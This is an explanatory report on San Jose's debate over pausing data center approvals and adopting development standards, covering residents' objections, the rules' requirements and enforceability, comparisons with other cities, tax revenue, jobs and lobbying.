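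The case for a study also supports a halt in Alviso more strongly than a citywide one. Silver Creek Valley Road is at the other end of San Jose, so generators there would add very little to the pollution in Alviso. The council could hold back approvals only where several projects are close together. That would be less disruptive than a citywide halt, though it would not satisfy people who mainly object to how the city makes decisions.

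Those people might not believe a study by the city either. York seems to have seen this problem. If officials were serious, she said, they would have told themselves, "let's get a group of scientists in here."

### Objections to the draft standards

Chu (2026) reported in *San Jose's draft data center development standards fall short* that residents and advocates said the October draft did not go far enough to protect their health and the environment. Critics made the same complaint to KQED about the version due before the council in December, saying the rules were too weak to protect people, air, water and wildlife. In *Don't let San Jose's mayor sell out the city*, an op-ed published the day before the vote, Brammer (2026) argued that the standards would sacrifice residents' rights as well as their health and environment.

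The critics made most of their more specific requests in the summer, before there was a draft, and several were still asking for the same things in December.

| Request | Who made it | Where it stood on 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing until the standards are in place | Kaufman, Hutchins-Knowles | Accepted in November |
| Make the standards "requirements, not hopes" | Hutchins-Knowles | Largely accepted, judging by KQED's description |
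| Study the chemicals that data centers discharge | Allgood | Partly met by sewer monitoring |
| Study the combined effects of projects in one area | Cayabyab, York | Not done before the vote |
| Make developers disclose whether a data center is for AI | Cayabyab | Unclear |
| Give residents or scientists the lead in writing the standards | Leeds, York | Not accepted; city staff wrote them |

The council's clearest concession between the October draft and the December version was the pause itself. It addressed the objection that projects might be approved under the old rules, but it did not make the new rules stricter. It is less clear how much the city changed the text of the rules. KQED reported in mid-November that they would require sewer monitoring and regular reports on water and power use, but the October draft may already have included both.

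Mahan said he was working with colleagues on separate legislation to ban PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals that researchers have linked to health problems. The ban would address part of Allgood's concern, but it was not in the standards the council was about to consider.

On 18 November, the day after the council voted for the pause, the Planning Commission unanimously recommended the standards on the condition that the city change who can approve new projects and give the commission a role, according to Chu (2026), in *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards*. This could help address the complaint that projects get too little public scrutiny.

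### The city's reply and the December march

Mahan responded to the demand for more time by saying that the city had already taken plenty. He said that staff had spent more than six months on the standards and held over 50 community meetings. Councilmember David Cohen's office told The Santa Clara that it had hosted a listening session just for Alviso and met with many community groups.

The city had gone a long way toward holding as many meetings as the five groups asked for in April. The groups had also asked for meetings in several languages and in each affected neighborhood, because working people often cannot attend council meetings and could not comment remotely. They wanted the outreach to come before the planning, but the city had started trying to attract data centers a year before its first listening session on the standards.

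Espinoza replied that he and Jose Villa, who co-founded Alviso in Action with him, had attended many of the meetings and raised their concerns, but "we haven't seen any of that implemented into the standards". He and Mahan could both be right. Fifty meetings are evidence that the city gave people a chance to speak, and comparing drafts of the standards would help show whether it acted on what they said.

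Two town halls that the coalition held just before the November vote did not help the city's case. Organizers invited Cohen to the one in Alviso, in his district, but he did not attend. Councilmember Michael Mulcahy attended the one in his district the day before. He acknowledged that many people there would prefer an outright moratorium and said, "I'm not asking you to trust this process blindly." But he did not explain why the city had decided against a longer halt, and he left before residents commented.

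On Saturday 5 December, dozens of people marched through San Jose. According to Focal News, they wanted the city to reject all new proposals until it had adopted a comprehensive policy, which is roughly what the pause already did. Mani asked for more, saying the standards due on 8 December "are not strong enough". One marcher, Moria Merriweather, carried a sign that read "Data centers fuel climate change". Stricter noise limits would not address that objection, though the renewable power requirement might address some of it. The April letter also raised climate change, citing a rise of nearly 50% in Google's emissions between 2019 and 2024.

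To get what they wanted, the marchers needed the council to send the standards back for more work and keep the pause going in the meantime. Approving the standards would end the pause, and rejecting them would leave the old rules in place for whenever the pause ended. By 7 December, KQED expected the council to approve the standards.

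## The case for building under strict city rules

Mahan and the four councilmembers who signed the November memo want San Jose to set demanding terms for data centers and then approve the projects that meet them. They expect companies to build data centers somewhere, and Mahan warned in August that if San Jose refuses, the industry will go to states with weaker environmental rules. They see the pause as a matter of fairness between developers, because one who applied in 2022 should not get easier terms than one who applies in 2027.

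*Model or Cautionary Tale?* (Mojadad, 2026) described the city's leaders as deciding how to limit the harm from data centers after years of welcoming them. Candelas told San José Spotlight that the public reaction showed "we need to approach data center development differently". He wanted developers to talk to neighbors early and keep talking to them. Mahan has focused more on what the companies would pay.

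Their argument depends on how easily a developer can go elsewhere. A company that trains AI models can often do so just as well in Nevada or Texas. If a ban would make it leave, expensive rules might too. Strict terms work best on companies that need to be in Silicon Valley, usually because their customers are there. But if San Jose refused those companies, they would probably look first at other Bay Area cities, where California's environmental law also applies. Mahan's warning about states with weaker rules is therefore most realistic for companies that can easily move, and his rules are least likely to keep those companies in San Jose.

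San Jose's agreement with PG&E lets it offer even those developers a grid connection, which is scarce. A developer who would wait years for power elsewhere may accept many conditions to get it sooner. That gives San Jose a better bargaining position than most cities have, at least while power is short.

### What the standards would require

On 7 December, KQED reported that the standards would require renewable power, recycled water or low-water cooling, sound dampeners and fees for affordable housing, among other rules. Its November story had also mentioned sewer monitoring and regular reports on water and power use. On the day of the memo, Mahan also promised that the city would require union labor, give no subsidies and make companies pay extra to bring down residents' energy rates, according to Focal News.

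These summaries list what the rules would cover but omit the specific limits, which largely determine how strict a rule is. Almost any modern system could pass as "low-water cooling" if the city defined the term loosely. It is easier to judge what each rule would add to existing law and practice.

| Subject | Requirement | Likely checker | Status before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Renewable power | City, from supply contracts | Binding if adopted |
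| Cooling | Recycled water or a low-water system | City plan checkers and inspectors | Binding if adopted |
| Noise | Sound dampeners | City inspectors | Binding if adopted |
| Sewage | Monitoring of discharges | Regional wastewater facility | Binding if adopted |
| Water and power use | Regular reports | City staff | Binding if adopted |
| Affordable housing | Fees | City, before construction | Binding if adopted |
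| Backup generators | Standards ordered in June | Regional air district | Existing permits already set limits |
| Public notice | A clear, consistent process | City staff | Ordered in June |
| Public space | Money for improvements | City staff | In the November framework; easy to negotiate case by case |
| Union labor | Use on projects | City or the unions | In the November framework; legally uncertain |
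| Residents' electricity bills | Payments into a fund | City staff | Mahan's proposal |
| PFAS | Ban | Undecided | Promised as separate legislation |

How binding the standards are depends on how the council adopts them. If it passes an ordinance, they become law for every project they cover. If it adopts them as a policy, they bind a developer only once the city writes them into a permit, and a later council could waive them more easily. The June order called for "uniform standards and best practices", and cities usually treat best practices as voluntary.

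### Power, water and sewage

KQED described the electricity rule in November as a requirement for carbon-neutral electricity and in December as a requirement for renewable power. A renewable requirement would be stricter, because California does not count nuclear plants or large dams as renewable, although neither burns fuel, and a carbon-neutral rule might also let a company buy offsets. The city may have changed the text between the two stories, or the difference may only be in the reporting.

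The city has a simple way to check compliance because it runs its own electricity supplier, San José Clean Energy, which buys power for PG&E to deliver. The city already promotes this supplier to data center developers. A developer that signed up for its fully renewable supply would need little further checking, while one that bought power elsewhere would have to show its contracts.

The renewable power rule could be one of the most expensive. A 99-megawatt data center running at full load all year would use about 867 million kilowatt-hours. If renewable power cost half a cent more per kilowatt-hour, the rule would cost that data center $4.3 million a year, which is within the range of tax revenue the city expects from each one. A company that already buys enough renewable power to match its use could have almost no extra cost. This estimate does not address whether such purchases cut emissions.

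The cooling rule would have changed much less. According to the City of San José's list, the data centers at Great Oaks and Fortune Drive use air cooling, and Microsoft's at Alviso-Milpitas Road uses recycled water. All three would probably have met the rule, as KQED describes it, without changes. The 49-megawatt research site on Rue Ferrari might not have met it, because its approved plans include evaporative chillers that run on drinking water. The city expected the site to use about 26,360 gallons a day. San Jose calls the site a large energy-use project rather than a data center, so the cooling rule may mostly affect buildings that the city doesn't call data centers.

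The city can require a developer to use recycled water only if a line reaches the site or the developer can afford to extend one. That is why the June order also backed Senate Bill 887, which covers recycled water lines among other things.

Sewer monitoring would fill a gap in federal rules, which require sewer agencies to control and inspect any plant that discharges at least 25,000 gallons a day of process wastewater. Cooling water that never touches a product does not count toward that figure, and most of the water a data center discharges is of that kind. An agency can still choose to regulate a data center, and San Jose's rule would presumably make this routine. The monitoring would be less useful if it relied on standard tests for metals and acidity, which would not find PFAS or many of the chemicals that companies add to cooling water.

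Mahan's promised PFAS ban would go further than monitoring. Some cooling fluids and fire-suppression chemicals contain PFAS. Several common refrigerants, including ones in ordinary air conditioners, also count as PFAS under the broadest scientific definition. A ban that used this definition would affect far more than data centers, while a narrow one could exempt most of the cooling fluids, refrigerants and fire-suppression chemicals a data center uses.

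The usage reports cost developers little, but they could be among the more useful rules. The city's list gives a maximum load for some projects but doesn't show how much power any operating data center actually uses. With several years of reports, officials could compare a developer's forecasts with what similar buildings had used, and residents could do the same if the city published the reports.

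### Generators, noise, light and notice

San Jose already limits generators through permits. One older set of city conditions caps testing and maintenance at 480 hours a year for all the generators together, or 24 hours each. The operator has to record the date and time of each test. The regional air district sets the maximum hours, and it issues and enforces an operating permit for each building or group of generators.

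A uniform city standard would save officials from negotiating the same conditions for each project, but it would make the air cleaner only if it required more than the air district does. According to CEQAnet, the backup generator that the district approved for Microsoft in May 2026 will have a particulate filter and a system that removes nitrogen oxides, so a city rule requiring that equipment would not have changed that generator.

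The zoning code already limits noise from an industrial site to 55 decibels at the boundary with a home. An inspector can check for the required sound dampeners before a building opens, but a building that has them all can still be too loud. Neighbors therefore also need the decibel limit, which someone has to check by measuring the noise once the fans are running. An older council policy covers outdoor lighting at private developments, and the city wrote it partly to keep the night sky dark for the Lick Observatory on Mount Hamilton.

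The rule on public notice mainly concerns city staff, whom the June order asked to build on the city's existing outreach policy. Sending notices beyond the 500-foot radius the city used at Holger Way would help, but sending them earlier may matter more. If a notice arrives with the hearing date, the developer has already designed the building and chosen the generators, and changes are expensive.

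### Labor, housing and the bill fund

The payments and the labor rule are the most distinctive parts of San Jose's plan and the hardest to impose by law.

San Jose has charged many new commercial buildings a fee for affordable housing since 2020. Cities usually justify such fees on the grounds that some of a building's workers will need affordable homes. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that fees a legislature sets for all developers are not exempt from the constitutional test for permit conditions, which requires a payment to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A data center has few workers for its size. At Silver Creek Valley Road, each dollar of the fee per square foot would raise $516,000, but the city would have trouble showing that a building with a few dozen employees created much need for housing.

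The fund to lower electricity bills has a similar problem. To justify a compulsory payment, San Jose would want to show that data centers raise residents' bills, but the city has made that harder by repeating PG&E's estimate that data centers will lower them.

Taking $5 a month off the electricity bill of each of San Jose's roughly 325,000 households would cost about $19.5 million a year, or $1.6 million per project if a dozen large projects split the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 99-megawatt data center running at full load would spend more than $80 million a year on electricity, so it could afford the payment. The dozen projects would have to be running first, though, and PG&E's target for connecting them is 2030. The city does not set PG&E's rates, so the simplest way to pass on the money would be a credit through San José Clean Energy.

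Requiring union labor on private land is even riskier. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bragdon* (1995), a federal appeals court struck down a Contra Costa County ordinance that required union-scale wages on large private industrial projects, because federal labor law leaves such terms to employers and workers. The same court later read that decision more narrowly, but an order to hire union members would go further than the county's wage rule.

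On the wastewater facility's land, the city could make union labor a condition of any deal with Prologis. Elsewhere, it can put the labor terms and payments into a development agreement. A developer may accept terms that the city could not impose, because the agreement protects the project from later rule changes. Some of Mahan's "requirements" may therefore become negotiated terms that vary by project. That would weaken his case for the pause, which was that everyone should face the same standards.

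It would also make the private meetings matter more. City lobbying records show 264 contacts about data centers or large power projects between 28 June and 28 November, nearly 38% of all lobbying contacts in that period, Focal News reported. Lobbyists contacted Manuel Pineda, the deputy city manager who runs the data center programs, 32 times. Prologis's lobbyists held more than a dozen meetings and calls with him. Jean Cohen, who leads the South Bay Labor Council, met Mahan and nine councilmembers about data centers and local hiring.

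Mahan defended the meetings by saying that every group, environmental or labor, needs to be able to explain technical concerns to city staff, and that officials should record the meetings publicly. This is reasonable when the city is writing general rules, since it needs to know what developers can build. It is less reassuring when officials are bargaining over one project's payments, because the company can return many times while neighbors may not know the terms are under discussion.

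### What happens when a data center breaks a rule

A permit's conditions apply to whoever owns the site, and San Jose can enforce them with fines or with proceedings to change, suspend or revoke the permit. The city has the most power before the building opens. The older permit conditions require a developer to complete certain tasks before the city will issue an occupancy permit, and a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in an empty building will usually complete them quickly.

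This works well for cooling systems and sound dampeners, which an inspector can see, and for a fee due before construction. But the rules on renewable power, sewage and reporting apply for as long as the data center operates. Ordinary code fines are small compared with the revenue of a 99-megawatt data center. Revoking the permit is a severe penalty, but a city would be very reluctant to shut down a building that stores the records of hospitals and banks.

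A payment tied to the breach would deter companies better. For example, an operator that failed to buy renewable power for a year could owe the city more than it had saved. PG&E pays for the staff who speed up the projects, but the city would also need staff to read the reports and check on the projects afterward, and someone will have to pay for them.

### One 99-megawatt project under both sets of rules

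Several developers in San Jose have chosen 99 megawatts for their projects, probably so they can ask for an exemption from state licensing and then get approval from the city. The California Energy Commission licenses fuel-burning power plants of 50 megawatts or more, and it treats a data center's backup generators as one plant. It can exempt plants of up to 100 megawatts.

Microsoft did this for its site on Alviso-Milpitas Road. It filed with the city in November 2019 for two buildings with 224 standby generators on about 65 acres. Microsoft sought the exemption so that it could proceed with local approval, according to the California Energy Commission's *Notice of Availability of a Draft Environmental Impact Report*. The state led the environmental review, and the city and the air district could rely on its report for their own permits.

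The design later changed, which required further review. The City of San Jose's *Addendum to the San José Data Center Final Environmental Impact Report* describes a new substation connected to PG&E's substation next door by two underground lines about 0.2 miles long. The project had stalled for a time before the city took it up again along with a 2022 request about parking, according to SFYIMBY's *Microsoft Data Center Approved by San Jose Planning Commission*. The city moved the planning commission's hearing from 12 to 26 March 2025, and the city's list dates the approval to 9 April.

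The process continued even after approval. The air district issued its permit in May 2026, and in July, according to CEQAnet, the state posted another notice covering works that included a 1,150-foot extension of McCarthy Lane.

If Microsoft filed the same project after the council adopted the standards, most of these steps would stay the same. The state would still lead the review, the air district would still issue generator permits, and PG&E would still have to build the connection. Microsoft would not have to change its cooling, because it already planned to use recycled water. It would have to buy renewable power, and to report its use and monitor its sewage for as long as the data center operated. It would also owe a housing fee of about $397,000 for each dollar the city charged per square foot, and possibly a payment into the bill fund. Neighbors might hear about the project sooner.

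The standards would therefore add more to Microsoft's obligations than to its wait. That supports the sponsors' claim that the city can impose strict rules and still get data centers built. It also means the standards would do little for residents who want fewer data centers, because none of these rules would have stopped the project.

If a project of more than 100 megawatts had generators that could carry its full load, it could not get the exemption, and a state license would replace the city's permit for the generators. The Energy Commission normally applies local rules when it issues a license, but it can override them if it finds that the public needs the plant and has no better alternative. San Jose would therefore have the least control over generators at the largest sites.

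### The Planning Commission asks for the decision

Data centers of the same size might also have different decision-makers. The Planning Commission heard the case for Microsoft's 99-megawatt project, but the planning director would decide the 99-megawatt project at Silver Creek Valley Road. Unless the rules change, that hearing would be less prominent than Microsoft's.

On 18 November the commission asked for a role in such decisions, Chu reported. The planning director works under the city manager, whose office also runs the program to attract data centers. Commissioners are residents whom the council appoints, and they question developers and vote in public.

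The change would also affect appeals. Appeals of the director's decisions on Special Use Permits normally go to the commission, and appeals of the commission's decisions go to the council. If the commission made the first decision, opponents could appeal a project to elected officials, who would have to vote on it by name.

San Jose's record gives little reason to expect more refusals. In 2023 the commission unanimously backed the data centers around Fortune Drive, leaving the final decision to the council, according to Local News Matters' *Proposed data center spurs North San Jose growth* (2023). It approved Microsoft's project two years later. In neighboring Santa Clara, though, the planning commission voted 4–3 in October 2024 to deny a 99-foot-tall data center that had a full environmental impact report, according to the city's *Projects Listing*. The developer appealed. A director who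 had worked with the applicant for two years would have been less likely to surprise it with a denial at the hearing.

The sponsors want to offer developers clear terms, and a developer that meets every standard will expect approval. But KQED describes the standards as a minimum, so a project could meet them all and still be wrong for its site. Leaving commissioners free to refuse such a project would give neighbors more reason to trust the rules, but it would also make approval harder for developers to predict.

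### Are these the strictest rules in the country?

On 12 November Mahan promised "the highest standards in the country in every area" that residents had raised. By December he was calling the rules "some of the highest, strictest" around, which is easier to defend.

Austin plans to be stricter than San Jose on size. Its council wants binding rules by the end of 2026 that would prohibit larger data centers and define the limit "as aggressively as possible", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council votes to regulate data centers*. Nothing in the accounts of San Jose's standards suggests a maximum size, and the city is processing a 250-megawatt project in Alviso. Austin's council also asked to hear about any request for more than 20 megawatts or 85 million gallons of water a year. The electricity threshold matches the one San Jose usually uses for a large energy-use project, but the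 water threshold is high, at nearly nine times what San Jose expects the Rue Ferrari site to use.

Tucson has focused on location. Its council approved rules in August 2026, a year after ordering staff to write them. The City of Tucson's *Large-Scale Data Centers Proposed Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the rules as a change to the development code, which is firmer than a policy. They define large-scale data centers separately and allow them only in certain areas. San Jose allows data centers with a Special Use Permit in five kinds of zone, from heavy industrial land to employment districts near transit, and developers have proposed others downtown under custom zoning.

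Vivek Bharathan, an organizer with the No Desert Data Center Coalition, called Tucson's limits "environmental racism" because the permitted areas are mostly in the south, where many low-income and Latino residents live, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026). San Jose would face the same complaint if it protected other neighborhoods by steering data centers toward Alviso.

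Other cities' rules apply to fewer data centers than San Jose's would. In July, after nearly six months of work, El Paso adopted a framework for evaluating "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's term for the largest ones, according to the City of El Paso's *City Adopts Data Center Policy Framework to Strengthen Oversight* (2026). San Jose's standards would also cover smaller ones. The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) lists nine areas of mandatory compliance for a single project and its developer. Setting terms this way can produce demanding conditions, but the next applicant can't know what to expect.

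Fresno would be stricter than all of them. Its council voted 7–0 in September to have staff draft a 10-year ban that would become permanent unless a later council changed it, The Business Journal reported. Mahan was presumably comparing San Jose with cities that intend to allow data centers.

San Jose wants to cover renewable power, water, noise, housing, union labor and residents' bills in one package, which would be unusually broad. The labor terms and the bill fund are its least certain parts. Without them, the rules would still be broad but fairly ordinary, unless the limits turned out to be strict.

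The comparison also weakens Mahan's warning that developers could move to states with weaker rules. A developer leaving California might well go to Arizona or Texas, but Tucson, El Paso and Austin all took up tighter rules within about a year of San Jose. The warning still applies because developers could build outside those cities' limits, though they have fewer and fewer easy alternatives.

### The vote on 8 December

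The council scheduled its vote for 8 December on the standards and the community benefit requirements. Adopting them would meet the sponsors' condition for ending the pause.

The council also had to decide how to handle the Planning Commission's recommendation to change who decides Special Use Permits. The zoning code assigns that decision, so the council would probably have to amend the code, which would take until at least mid-January through the ordinary process. If the council adopted the standards first and left the commission's change for later, the planning director could approve data centers under the new rules in the meantime.

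## The case against pausing, and what data centers bring in taxes and jobs

Khara Boender, a spokesperson for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told San José Spotlight in August that moratoriums put off investors and make a community look "closed for business". Boender wanted local leaders to work with companies on "reasonable regulatory frameworks" instead.

San Jose was more exposed to this criticism than most cities because it had promised large power users "speed and certainty of power delivery" when it announced its agreement with PG&E (City of San José, 2025). A developer who takes up that offer has to buy land, reserve grid capacity and order transformers long before the building opens. Equinix, which runs data centers in south San Jose, paid for the upgrades to PG&E's substation there.

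The direct cost of a short pause is small. Suppose a developer has spent $50 million on land, design and deposits and pays 7% interest. A three-week pause would cost it about $200,000 and a year-long pause $3.5 million, on a project that could easily cost a billion dollars to build. Losing a customer is a bigger risk. A cloud company that needs servers running by 2028 will rent them elsewhere if San Jose can't tell the developer when the project can proceed.

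Boender's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended halt than against the pause the council adopted. Boender was also responding to the August demand for an emergency moratorium, when the standards were almost four months away. But lenders may have noticed that city officials saw no need for a moratorium in August and that the council voted for one in November, and they could reasonably wonder whether a similar reversal might happen again.

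The coalition reasonably argues that rules can achieve what a pause would, but only for projects the city approves after the rules take effect. Holger Way was approved before then. Councilmember David Cohen thought this gap was small because developers "want to use the latest and cleanest technology" anyway. Some surely do, but the city has less power over the others until the standards are in force.

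The industry's support for regulation has limits, too. CalMatters' *The data center backlash is here* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies backing data center construction were spending heavily in Sacramento to "stop or defang" seven bills. A company can oppose a particular bill and still want sensible rules, but the companies and San Jose's critics would probably disagree about which rules are sensible.

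### What the unions want

KQED counted labor unions among the "data center backers" who lobbied the city. The unions mainly want construction jobs for local workers on union terms. The South Bay Labor Council, a federation of local unions, and the building trades unions, which represent construction workers, seem to have taken no public position on the pause itself.

The electricians' union had reasons both to support and to oppose the pause. A pause delays work, but a developer who got approval before the standards were in place might not have to meet any labor requirement. Mahan promised a union labor requirement on the same day he proposed the pause, so the union could sensibly have preferred to wait three weeks. A halt of a year or more would be a much worse trade for its members, especially since the city may not be able to enforce the requirement on private land.

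The people who marched in December for a longer halt wanted stronger labor standards as well as environmental ones, according to Focal News. Better terms for workers are therefore one of the few things both sides have asked for, though they disagree about whether the projects should go ahead.

### Where the tax estimate comes from

The city announced that each data center would generate an estimated $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year in taxes, but did not show how it calculated this. GovTech's *Data Center First to Connect Under San Jose, PG&E Deal* describes a 2025 city memo that is probably the basis for the estimate. In the memo, the city estimated that a single 99-megawatt data center could generate $3.5 million to $6.4 million a year. The similar ranges suggest that the announced estimate is also for a very large data center, and that smaller ones would pay less.

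A rough calculation gives a similar answer. San Jose charges a 5% tax on electricity bills. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 99-megawatt data center running at full load would spend $87 million a year on electricity and pay $4.3 million in tax. The tax would be $3.5 million at 8 cents and $6.5 million at 15 cents, which covers nearly all of the memo's range without counting property tax.

Most of the property tax on data centers goes to schools, the county and other agencies, so the city gets less than the buildings' value might suggest. If the city kept an eighth of the basic 1% tax, a data center with a taxable value of $1 billion would bring it $1.25 million a year.

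Few data centers run at full load, though, because tenants move in over several years and operators keep spare capacity. At two-thirds load and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility tax would be $2.9 million, or about $4.1 million with the property tax. The city's range is reasonable for a 99-megawatt data center, but a data center would reach the top of it only with heavy use, expensive power or both.

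In January, Mahan said that Equinix's new data center in south San Jose would generate about $2.5 million a year in net revenue for the general fund, enough to hire 12 police officers, according to PG&E (2026). GovTech reported the $2.5 million as additional revenue from 20 new megawatts, which brought the site's total to 40. That works out to $125,000 per megawatt if divided by 20 megawatts, about twice the top of the memo's range, or $62,500 if divided by 40, which fits the range. The 40-megawatt total is probably the right one to use.

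All of these figures are forecasts. The taxes San Jose already collects each year from its roughly 20 data centers would be better evidence than another estimate, and the city could publish the total without revealing any one company's bill.

### What the pending projects are worth, and what a delay would cost

Multiplying the city's range by the six projects on its July list gives $20.4 million to $40.8 million a year. That is probably too high, since some of the projects are much smaller than others. Silver Creek Valley Road has 99 megawatts in 516,000 square feet. If the other five used as much power per square foot, all six would total about 439 megawatts and bring in $15.5 million to $28.4 million a year at the memo's rates.

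The City of San José's *2026-2027 Proposed Operating Budget* lists a general fund of $1.715 billion. The six projects would add 0.9% to 1.7% to that fund, enough to pay for roughly 75 to 135 police officers by Mahan's measure. The first ten projects under the PG&E agreement, which total 880 megawatts, would add 1.8% to 3.3% if all of them paid at the memo's rates.

The table shows the most a delay could cost the city. The last row leaves out Terraine Street and Park Avenue, where the developers could build something other than a data center.

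| Projects | One-year delay | One-month delay | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, at the city's full range | $20.4–40.8 million | $1.7–3.4 million | $1.2–2.3 million |
| All six, adjusted for size | $15.5–28.4 million | $1.3–2.4 million | $0.9–1.6 million |
| Four without an alternative plan, adjusted for size | $10.8–19.7 million | $0.9–1.6 million | $0.6–1.1 million |

These sums hold only if a month's delay in approval delays opening by a month, and often it won't. PG&E's target for connecting the projects is 2030, and a developer who can't get power until 2029 could open on the same day whether the permit came in December or January. None of the six projects seemed close to approval in November, so a three-week pause probably cost almost nothing. A one-year halt could cost millions, though it would delay some projects by less than a year.

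San Jose does need the money. In the City of San José's *March Budget Message for Fiscal Year 2026-2027* (2026), Mahan cited a forecast of an ongoing $56 million shortfall in the general fund, with another $27 million expected the following year. Sales tax revenue was barely growing. Utility tax revenue, which was $129.8 million in 2023–24 according to city budget figures, was growing faster, but the city did not expect that to last.

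New data centers would come too late for those two budgets. An anonymous blog, breakingnewsupdates4u (2026), carried what looks like a reposted news story saying that the city's forecast leaves out taxes from data centers still in development. The source is weak, but leaving out that revenue would be ordinary caution for a budget office. If the story is right, a delay would cost the city future tax revenue but would not add to the shortfall it has already forecast.

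Losing a project would be more serious than delaying it. If the developer of one 99-megawatt project left permanently and nobody replaced it, the city would lose as much in four and a half years as it would by delaying all six projects for one year. The industry is warning about this risk, which exists only if pauses drive developers away.

San Jose has some protection against losing tax revenue, because more developers want power there than PG&E can quickly supply. By July 2025, the utility had requests for nearly 2,000 megawatts from data centers in the San Jose area. If one developer gave up its place in line for power, another could probably use the capacity, and the city would lose the taxes only for the years it took to replace the first project.

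### Santa Clara earns about the same per megawatt

Santa Clara owns its electric utility, Silicon Valley Power, so it might earn far more from each data center than San Jose can. Carolyn Schuk of The Silicon Valley Voice reported that data centers added $45 million to Santa Clara's finances in 2024–25, equal to 13% of its $342 million general fund.

But that total includes the utility's whole $34.5 million payment to the general fund, part of which comes from the bills of homes, offices and factories. According to a City of Santa Clara fact sheet, data centers account for about $16 million of a roughly $33 million payment. The city also receives $200,000 to $400,000 in property tax from data centers and part of the $4.96 million they generate in sales and use taxes. Together that is between $16 million and $21 million, or about 5% to 6% of the general fund.

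That comes to between $300,000 and $400,000 for each of the 55 data centers, around a tenth of the low end of San Jose's estimate. The main reason is that Santa Clara's data centers are smaller. Procos (2026), who runs Silicon Valley Power, put Santa Clara's peak load at 714 megawatts and the data centers' share of power use at 55%. That suggests a combined peak of about 390 megawatts, or about 7 megawatts per data center.

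Santa Clara gets roughly $41,000 to $55,000 a year per megawatt, and the figures in San Jose's memo work out to $35,000 to $65,000. The amounts are similar because Silicon Valley Power pays 5% of its revenue into Santa Clara's general fund, and San Jose taxes electricity bills at the same rate.

The comparison is a little worse for San Jose than it looks, because Santa Clara's figure is based on the power data centers actually draw, while San Jose's is based on the most they could draw. A San Jose data center that peaked at two-thirds of its maximum would have to pay 50% more tax per megawatt used to match the memo's figure. PG&E's higher prices could make up much of that difference, because the tax rises with the electricity bill.

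Owning the utility does give Santa Clara other advantages. It can charge a new 50-megawatt data center a fee of about $30 million toward expanding the grid, and its council decides how to divide costs among customers. In San Jose, PG&E and state regulators make those decisions.

### Few permanent jobs, many construction jobs

Microsoft (2025) estimates that building new data centers in California typically takes 350 construction workers and about 2.2 million hours of work, or about three years of full-time work per worker. Once open, each building employs about 50 people.

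A company has little reason to understate the jobs it creates, so 50 is unlikely to be far too low. Virginia's legislative auditors, who studied the country's largest data center market in 2024, also found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building had about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors.

At that rate, the seven data center buildings in San Jose's six pending applications would employ about 350 people. The largest buildings might need more. Construction could provide about 2,100 jobs, though not all at once, if each project took as many workers as Microsoft estimates. Most of the jobs would therefore be in construction, which is why the building trades care about these projects more than many other unions do.

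PG&E forecasts that 15 data centers in the South Bay would bring 25,000 jobs, $390 million in sales tax and $227 million in property tax, GovTech reported. That is almost 1,700 jobs per data center. At Microsoft's rates, 15 single-building projects would have far fewer, with 5,250 construction workers and 750 permanent employees.

PG&E may have counted jobs at suppliers, or counted a construction worker once for each year on site. Both methods are common in economic forecasts, but neither measures how many people will work at a given data center. The tax figures are also hard to use, because they don't specify a time period and much of the money would go to the state, the county and schools.

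Because data centers have few employees, they add hardly any traffic to the roads and bring no children to the parks or libraries, so San Jose keeps most of the tax it collects from them. The case for data centers is much stronger on tax revenue than on jobs.

### What else the land could hold

A developer wants to build 630,000 square feet of data centers on 22 acres on Orchard Parkway, where perhaps 100 people would work. The same space could hold about 800 factory workers at one per 800 square feet, or 2,100 office workers at one per 300. These densities are rough, and the comparison assumes that somebody wants to build a factory or offices there. It is hard to find a company that could fill 630,000 square feet of offices. For some sites, the realistic alternative to a data center in the next few years may be a warehouse or an empty lot.

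Prologis has proposed building data centers and factories on the land by the wastewater facility. Construction Owners' *San Jose picks Prologis for 400MW data center campus* describes four data centers of up to 99 megawatts each and 785,000 square feet of manufacturing space. At the same rough density, the factories could employ almost 1,000 people, about five times as many as the data centers. Since the city controls the land, it could require Prologis to build both at the same time. Otherwise the company could build the data centers first and put off the factories indefinitely.

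The downtown plans complicate the usual objection that data centers take land from housing. Together the three plans include 1,900 homes:

- **Terraine Street:** The developer would build 345 homes with or without the data center. The version without it has a nine-story garage with 621 parking spaces, which could later become offices. The data center would take the place of parking and possible offices.
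- **Park Avenue:** The alternative is an office project that the city has already approved. Only the data center version has the 391 homes.
- **South 1st Street:** The developer would tear down a three-story office building to make room for the data center and 1,164 homes. The application has no version without a data center.

A long moratorium could delay as many as 1,555 homes at Park Avenue and South 1st Street. The developers presumably hope rent from the data centers will help pay for apartment towers that are hard to finance on their own.

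Developers might also build only the data center, which is the profitable part, and leave out the homes. A permit for a data center and three residential towers lets a developer build all four buildings but does not normally require it to. San Jose could address this by not letting the data center open until work on the homes had reached a certain stage. Without such a condition, the council should be cautious about counting the homes as a benefit of the data centers.

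### Lobbying at City Hall

Companies and unions lobbied city officials often. Lobbyists reported 264 contacts about data centers and large power projects in five months, compared with 193 about all housing developments, according to Focal News' *San José Council to Decide Data Center Rules After Record Lobbying Surge* (2026).

| Who lobbied | Whom they met | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Google officials | Mahan and councilmembers, several times | The 250-megawatt project in Alviso |
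| Lobbyists for Prologis | Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda, in more than a dozen meetings and calls | Data center projects in north and south San Jose |
| Jean Cohen, South Bay Labor Council | Mahan and nine councilmembers | Data centers and local hiring |

Pineda had 32 contacts with lobbyists, the most of any official. Vincent Rocha, a senior adviser to Mahan, had 24, and Mahan and David Cohen had 14 each. These four people account for at most a third of all contacts, so the lobbying reached well beyond the officials in charge of the standards.

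Some of these contacts were a normal part of doing business with the city. San Jose invites developers to get in touch, and its *Powering San José* web page offers them "concierge-style support" with zoning, permits and power. Prologis is also negotiating for public land, which would be hard to do without talking to Pineda. A count of contacts doesn't distinguish questions about permits from attempts to weaken rules.

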